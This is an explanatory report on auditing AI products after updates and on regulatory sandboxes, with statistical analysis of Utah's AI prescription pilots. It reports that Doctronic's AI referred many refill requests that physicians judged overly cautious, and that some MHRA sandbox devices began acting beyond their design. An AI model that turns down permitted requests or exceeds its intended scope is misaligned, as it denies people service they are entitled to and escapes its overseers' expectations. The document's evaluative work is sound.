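Any change to the committed files breaks the match with the certificate. A sensible rule would suspend the certificate until the auditor has compared the new version with the tested one. Requiring a full audit after every change would discourage vendors from fixing bugs, and letting vendors decide which changes are minor would make the certificate nearly worthless.

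Comparing the old and new versions takes little work because nobody has to decide who is qualified. The vendor commits to the new version, and the auditor then runs both on, say, 3,000 recent résumés from women. If no decision changes, the true share of changed decisions is probably below 0.1%. Since 40% of the women are qualified, their false rejection rate would then have moved by at most about a quarter of a percentage point. The certificate could set a limit in advance, perhaps half a percentage point, and require a new test for any larger change.

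The auditor has to compare each new version with the one originally tested, not with the previous one. Otherwise, a vendor that releases weekly updates could move the rate by a quarter of a point each time, or 13 points in a year, without triggering a test.

| What changes | What the auditor should do |
|---|---|
| The vendor moves the same files to new servers | Check a sample of decisions, since different chips may round differently |
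| The vendor fixes a bug in the code that reads résumés | Compare the two versions, including on résumés that triggered the bug |
| The vendor raises the rejection score from 50 to 60 | Recalculate the error rates from the scores in the original test |
| The vendor retrains or replaces the model | Run a new test on fresh résumés, unless the comparison shows almost no changes |
| The hospital starts using the screener for a different kind of job | Run a new test, even though the commitment still matches |

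Comparing answers on ordinary cases works less well for checking claims about rare dangers. An update could leave a chatbot's answers to 3,000 everyday questions unchanged and still stop it from refusing to help with a biological weapon. For such claims, the auditor should repeat the original dangerous-request tests after every update to the model or its filters.

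## What do regulatory sandboxes check, and who learns the result?

A regulator can also run a regulatory sandbox, a program of supervised trials in which vendors' products are used on real people under agreed conditions. A trial can show how patients, doctors or employers respond to the product, which a test on stored records can't. The regulator usually learns much more than the public does, and in the EU the vendor can block publication of the final report.

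### How does a sandbox run?

Utah has described its procedure unusually fully. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy accepts companies whose AI products conflict with a state rule. Going by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, a medical product goes through roughly these stages:

1. The company applies with a short proposal, followed by one of 20 to 50 pages or more on the product, its risks and the planned trial. Outside experts review the longer version.
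2. The company provides a demonstration or a test version, which the office's staff try to break. The two sides then agree on the safeguards and on what the company must report.
3. The trial starts. The company sends data every month and meets the office to discuss them.
4. By the end of the 11th month, the company reports on safety, benefits and lessons. It can use this report to ask for an extension or a change in the law.

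If the résumé screener went through a sandbox, most of the trial's value to outsiders would depend on the second stage. The regulator could require false rejection rates for each sex, and could require that someone other than the vendor decide which applicants are qualified. If the plan covered only selection rates, the trial would yield only another impact ratio of 0.95 after a year of supervision.

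Some sandboxes relax rules. Utah made exceptions to its laws on professional licensing, scope of practice and telehealth prescribing for its first AI prescribing pilot, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*. Others keep the rules as they are and help companies follow them. Hidalgo (2026) argues for this kind in Europe in *Qué es un 'sandbox', la infraestructura que Europa necesita*. On December 4, 2026, EU member states agreed on common principles for sandboxes in all fields, and these allow temporary exemptions, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). The principles are a recommendation, which Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, described as non-binding when the European Commission proposed it in September.

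A regulator that relaxes a rule has more power over the company than one that only gives advice, because it can end the exemption and make the product illegal again. It also bears more responsibility if someone gets hurt. A company in an advisory sandbox can often leave if it dislikes the results.

In Utah, the public can read the signed agreement and the company's proposal, with trade secrets removed. The office also sees the redacted parts, the monthly data and the product itself. It expects companies to publish a quarterly report that compares how often human reviewers disagreed with the AI and how often they disagreed with each other. The comparison is useful because an AI that disagrees with doctors in 9% of cases may be no worse than a second doctor.

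### What do the EU's rules require?

The AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, moved the deadline from August 2, 2026 to August 2, 2027 (CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*). Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026) cites a count by the European Parliament's research service showing that only Spain had a sandbox running in August 2025. Five countries were setting one up and sixteen had announced no plans. Spain's sandbox had taken in 12 high-risk systems. Other countries may have opened sandboxes since then. The EU's AI Office can also set up an EU-wide sandbox, which the Commission's original proposal scheduled for 2028, according to CMS's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

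Under Article 57 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, the vendor and the national authority agree on a plan for testing the system for a limited time before it goes on sale. The authority explains the rules and points out risks, and it can stop the testing if the vendor can't reduce a serious risk. Authorities may not fine the vendor for violating the Act if the vendor followed the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, but the vendor remains liable for harm to other people.

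At the end, the authority writes an exit report on the tests, their results and the lessons. The vendor can use the report in its pre-sale conformity assessment, but it isn't a certificate and doesn't replace the assessment. Regulators and outside assessors have to take the report positively into account, mainly to speed up their own work.

The exit report becomes public only if the vendor and the authority explicitly agree. Even the Commission needs the vendor's agreement to read it. The vendor of the résumé screener could therefore agree to publish a report showing a false rejection rate of 5% for women, but refuse if the rate were 8%. National authorities must publish annual reports or summaries about their sandboxes, but these needn't give each product's error rates. An employer considering the screener should ask for the exit report. If the employer knows that the vendor took part in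 a sandbox, a refusal to show the report is some evidence that the results were unfavorable.

A vendor may not need a sandbox to test on real applicants. *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) reports that the Omnibus widened the scope for real-world testing outside sandboxes, including for recruitment tools. Its publisher, ACT, is an industry group that welcomed the change. Under the 2024 version of the Act, a real-world test outside a sandbox needs a plan approved by the authority, informed consent from the participants, and a way to reverse the system's decisions. The vendor reports the outcome to the authority, but nobody writes an exit report.

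### What have the British and Singaporean programs published?

Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, runs a sandbox for medical AI called the AI Airlock. Since 2024 it has completed two phases with 11 companies, whose products include note-taking software and tools for diagnosing cancer (MHRA's *AI Airlock*). The main aim, according to MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report*, is to find out how well current regulation works for such products. In the second phase, some devices without guardrails started doing things they weren't designed for. That matters for all four checks, because a test of a device's intended use wouldn't cover its new use.

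The MHRA publishes a good deal, including a case study for each product in the second phase. But its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* explains that the regulator only helped to frame the questions and advised on the tests. The companies ran all the tests and analysed the results themselves, and their conclusions are not the MHRA's official position. An error rate in one of these case studies is therefore the vendor's figure, though it comes from a test that a regulator helped to design. The University of Michigan's study of Epic's sepsis model is much stronger evidence, because the university's researchers measured the model's performance themselves.

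The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, has published less so far about its AI Live Testing program. It planned two groups of about five to ten firms each (FCA, 2025). The first included the banks NatWest, Monzo and Santander, and the second is testing uses such as credit score insights and money laundering detection, according to Professional Paraplanner's *FCA announces second cohort for AI live testing* (2026). The tests end this year, and the FCA has promised an evaluation report in the first quarter of 2027 (FCA, 2026). Until then, outsiders know which firms are taking part and roughly what they are testing, but can't compare the results with the firms' claims. The report will be most useful to outsiders if it gives error rates for each system, even if it doesn't name the firms.

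Singapore's program mainly arranges outside testing rather than exempting companies from rules. In 2025 the government-backed AI Verify Foundation paired 17 organizations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. It published the lessons that May and opened a continuing sandbox in July. The lessons were mostly about how to test: deciding which risks matter for the particular use, not expecting suitable test data to exist already, checking the steps inside an application as well as its final output, and being careful about using one AI model to grade another. This is good advice for the screener's vendor, but a customer can't use it to find out how often a particular product errs.

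### What does Utah's acne pilot measure?

On October 5, 2026, the company Nolla Health announced that Utah had authorized its AI to issue initial prescriptions for acne, whereas earlier pilots in the state had covered only refills. An adult patient verifies their identity, fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles. Within about 15 minutes, the app produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. The AI can prescribe only low-risk treatments applied to the skin, and it must block or refer some patients, including those who are pregnant or have severe acne.

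ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes the company's description of the three stages:

| Stage | Patients | What physicians review | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before it reaches the patient | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
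| 3 | All later patients | A 10% sample each month, plus every escalation or side effect | None stated |

To move up a stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that the AI must not have missed any "hard stops", the cases it has to block.

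Suppose the first 100 prescriptions contain no faults. When *n* tests produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, so this result would rule out a fault rate above about 3%, but not a rate of 2%. If 10,000 people later used the app, a 2% rate would mean 200 faulty prescriptions. If there were still no faults after the 500th patient, the limit would fall to 0.6%.

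However, Nolla can pass even if physicians disagree with 5 of its first 100 prescriptions. With that result, the 95% confidence interval for the true disagreement rate would run from about 1.6% to 11.3%. An AI with a true rate of 8% would have about an 18% chance of passing.

The requirement of no serious adverse events is even easier to meet by luck. If one prescription in 1,000 caused serious harm, there would be about a 90% chance that none of the first 100 patients was harmed. Physicians also stop any bad prescription they notice in the first stage, so the absence of harm there is partly due to them.

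In the third stage, it may take a while for a rare fault to appear in the sample. If Nolla issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and five are faulty, a 10% sample has about a 41% chance of including at least one of them. Over three months, the chance rises to about 79%. Side effects might reveal some faults sooner, but a patient who gets a useless cream may stop using it without reporting the problem.

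The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy set a higher threshold for Legion Health, one of the companies with a refill pilot. It requires more than 98% agreement on Legion's first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. Nolla's lower threshold seems odd, because the office says that starting a treatment carries more clinical responsibility than renewing one. The best justification is probably that the wrong acne cream does little harm.

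### What did the refill pilot find?

In Utah's first prescribing pilot, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months, which were released in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the physicians who reviewed those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. When a physician did not approve a renewal, a second physician reviewed the case. Either the first or the second physician found renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

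The 97% figure is generous because a second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If both physicians had needed to approve each renewal, agreement would have been at most 91%. Nolla's first stage is better designed because two physicians independently review every prescription.

The AI declined to renew in the other 28% of cases and referred the patient to a human. Physicians thought 31% of the clinical referrals were overly cautious. If the clinical referrals were typical of all referrals, the AI turned down about 9 of every 100 requests unnecessarily and recommended about 66 that the first physician also approved. That would make its false rejection rate about 9 out of 75, or 12%. Unlike the screener's rejected applicants, these patients still got a human decision.

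The sample was small and the reviewing physicians were Doctronic's own. Utah has started an independent review. Before that, a third-party team had attacked the system and found potential vulnerabilities, which the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page disclosed in an update about three months into the pilot. The office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. It also said that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents and did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

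Under the original plan, Doctronic could apply to leave the first phase after 250 prescriptions in total, little more than one for each drug. The state has since corrected this weakness by requiring 250 in each group of medications before that group can advance. A one-off audit would not have given the regulator a chance to change the test.

### Can a sandbox's regulator be trusted to judge the result?

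Several critics think Utah moved too fast. In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after it was made, and called for the pilot's immediate suspension. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), 11 of the board's 14 members signed the letter. The state kept the pilot going, with a physician still approving every refill, and set up a working group with the board. Mello, in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), had objected in March that there was little evidence before the launch and no plan for an independent evaluation or public findings. Utah has since partly addressed the objections about independent evaluation and public findings.

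The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objects to the staged design because human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". But if physicians approved every prescription forever, nobody would learn how the AI performs without them. How much evidence the state requires before it reduces the review matters more than the staging, and 100 patients seems too few except for low-risk drugs such as acne cream.

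A regulator that has promoted a sandbox may also want its trials to succeed. Fostering innovation is one of the Utah office's three official objectives, alongside protecting the public and learning how people use AI. The office has some safeguards against this bias. The state's licensing division has to approve each agreement, and the office checks companies' key figures and can end a pilot at any time. On November 24, seven weeks after Nolla's announcement, the office posted draft rules for clinical AI for the 2027 legislative session. Nolla's first two stages take at least twelve weeks. The timing suggests that the office isn't waiting for all of its evidence, but the draft isn't lenient toward the companies. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) says the draft counts review as meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluates the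 specific output for the specific patient before it reaches them. Nolla's second and third stages would not meet that definition.

Sandbox participants are also few, and they volunteer. A company that expects bad results has little reason to apply, so good results from 11 medical products or a dozen Spanish systems are weak evidence about the rest of the market. This limitation matters a lot to a legislator who wants to relax a rule for everyone, but less to someone checking one participant's claim.

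Customers may also mistake participation for approval. Nolla's contract, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), states that Utah does not endorse the product and bars the company from implying otherwise in its advertising. But the contract allows factual statements, and Nolla has truthfully announced that its pilot is the first of its kind authorized by a state regulator. Many patients will presumably take this as a recommendation.

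Investors seem to react in a similar way. In *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, Giulio Cornelli and colleagues studied the FCA's older sandbox for financial firms. Firms that entered raised about 15% more capital afterwards than firms that hadn't, their chance of raising any capital rose by about half, and more of them survived. The researchers thought participation reduced both investors' uncertainty about a firm and the firm's regulatory costs. The study is good evidence that a place in a sandbox is valuable to a company, but it doesn't show that the company's product is safer, because the researchers did not measure whether customers suffered fewer errors.
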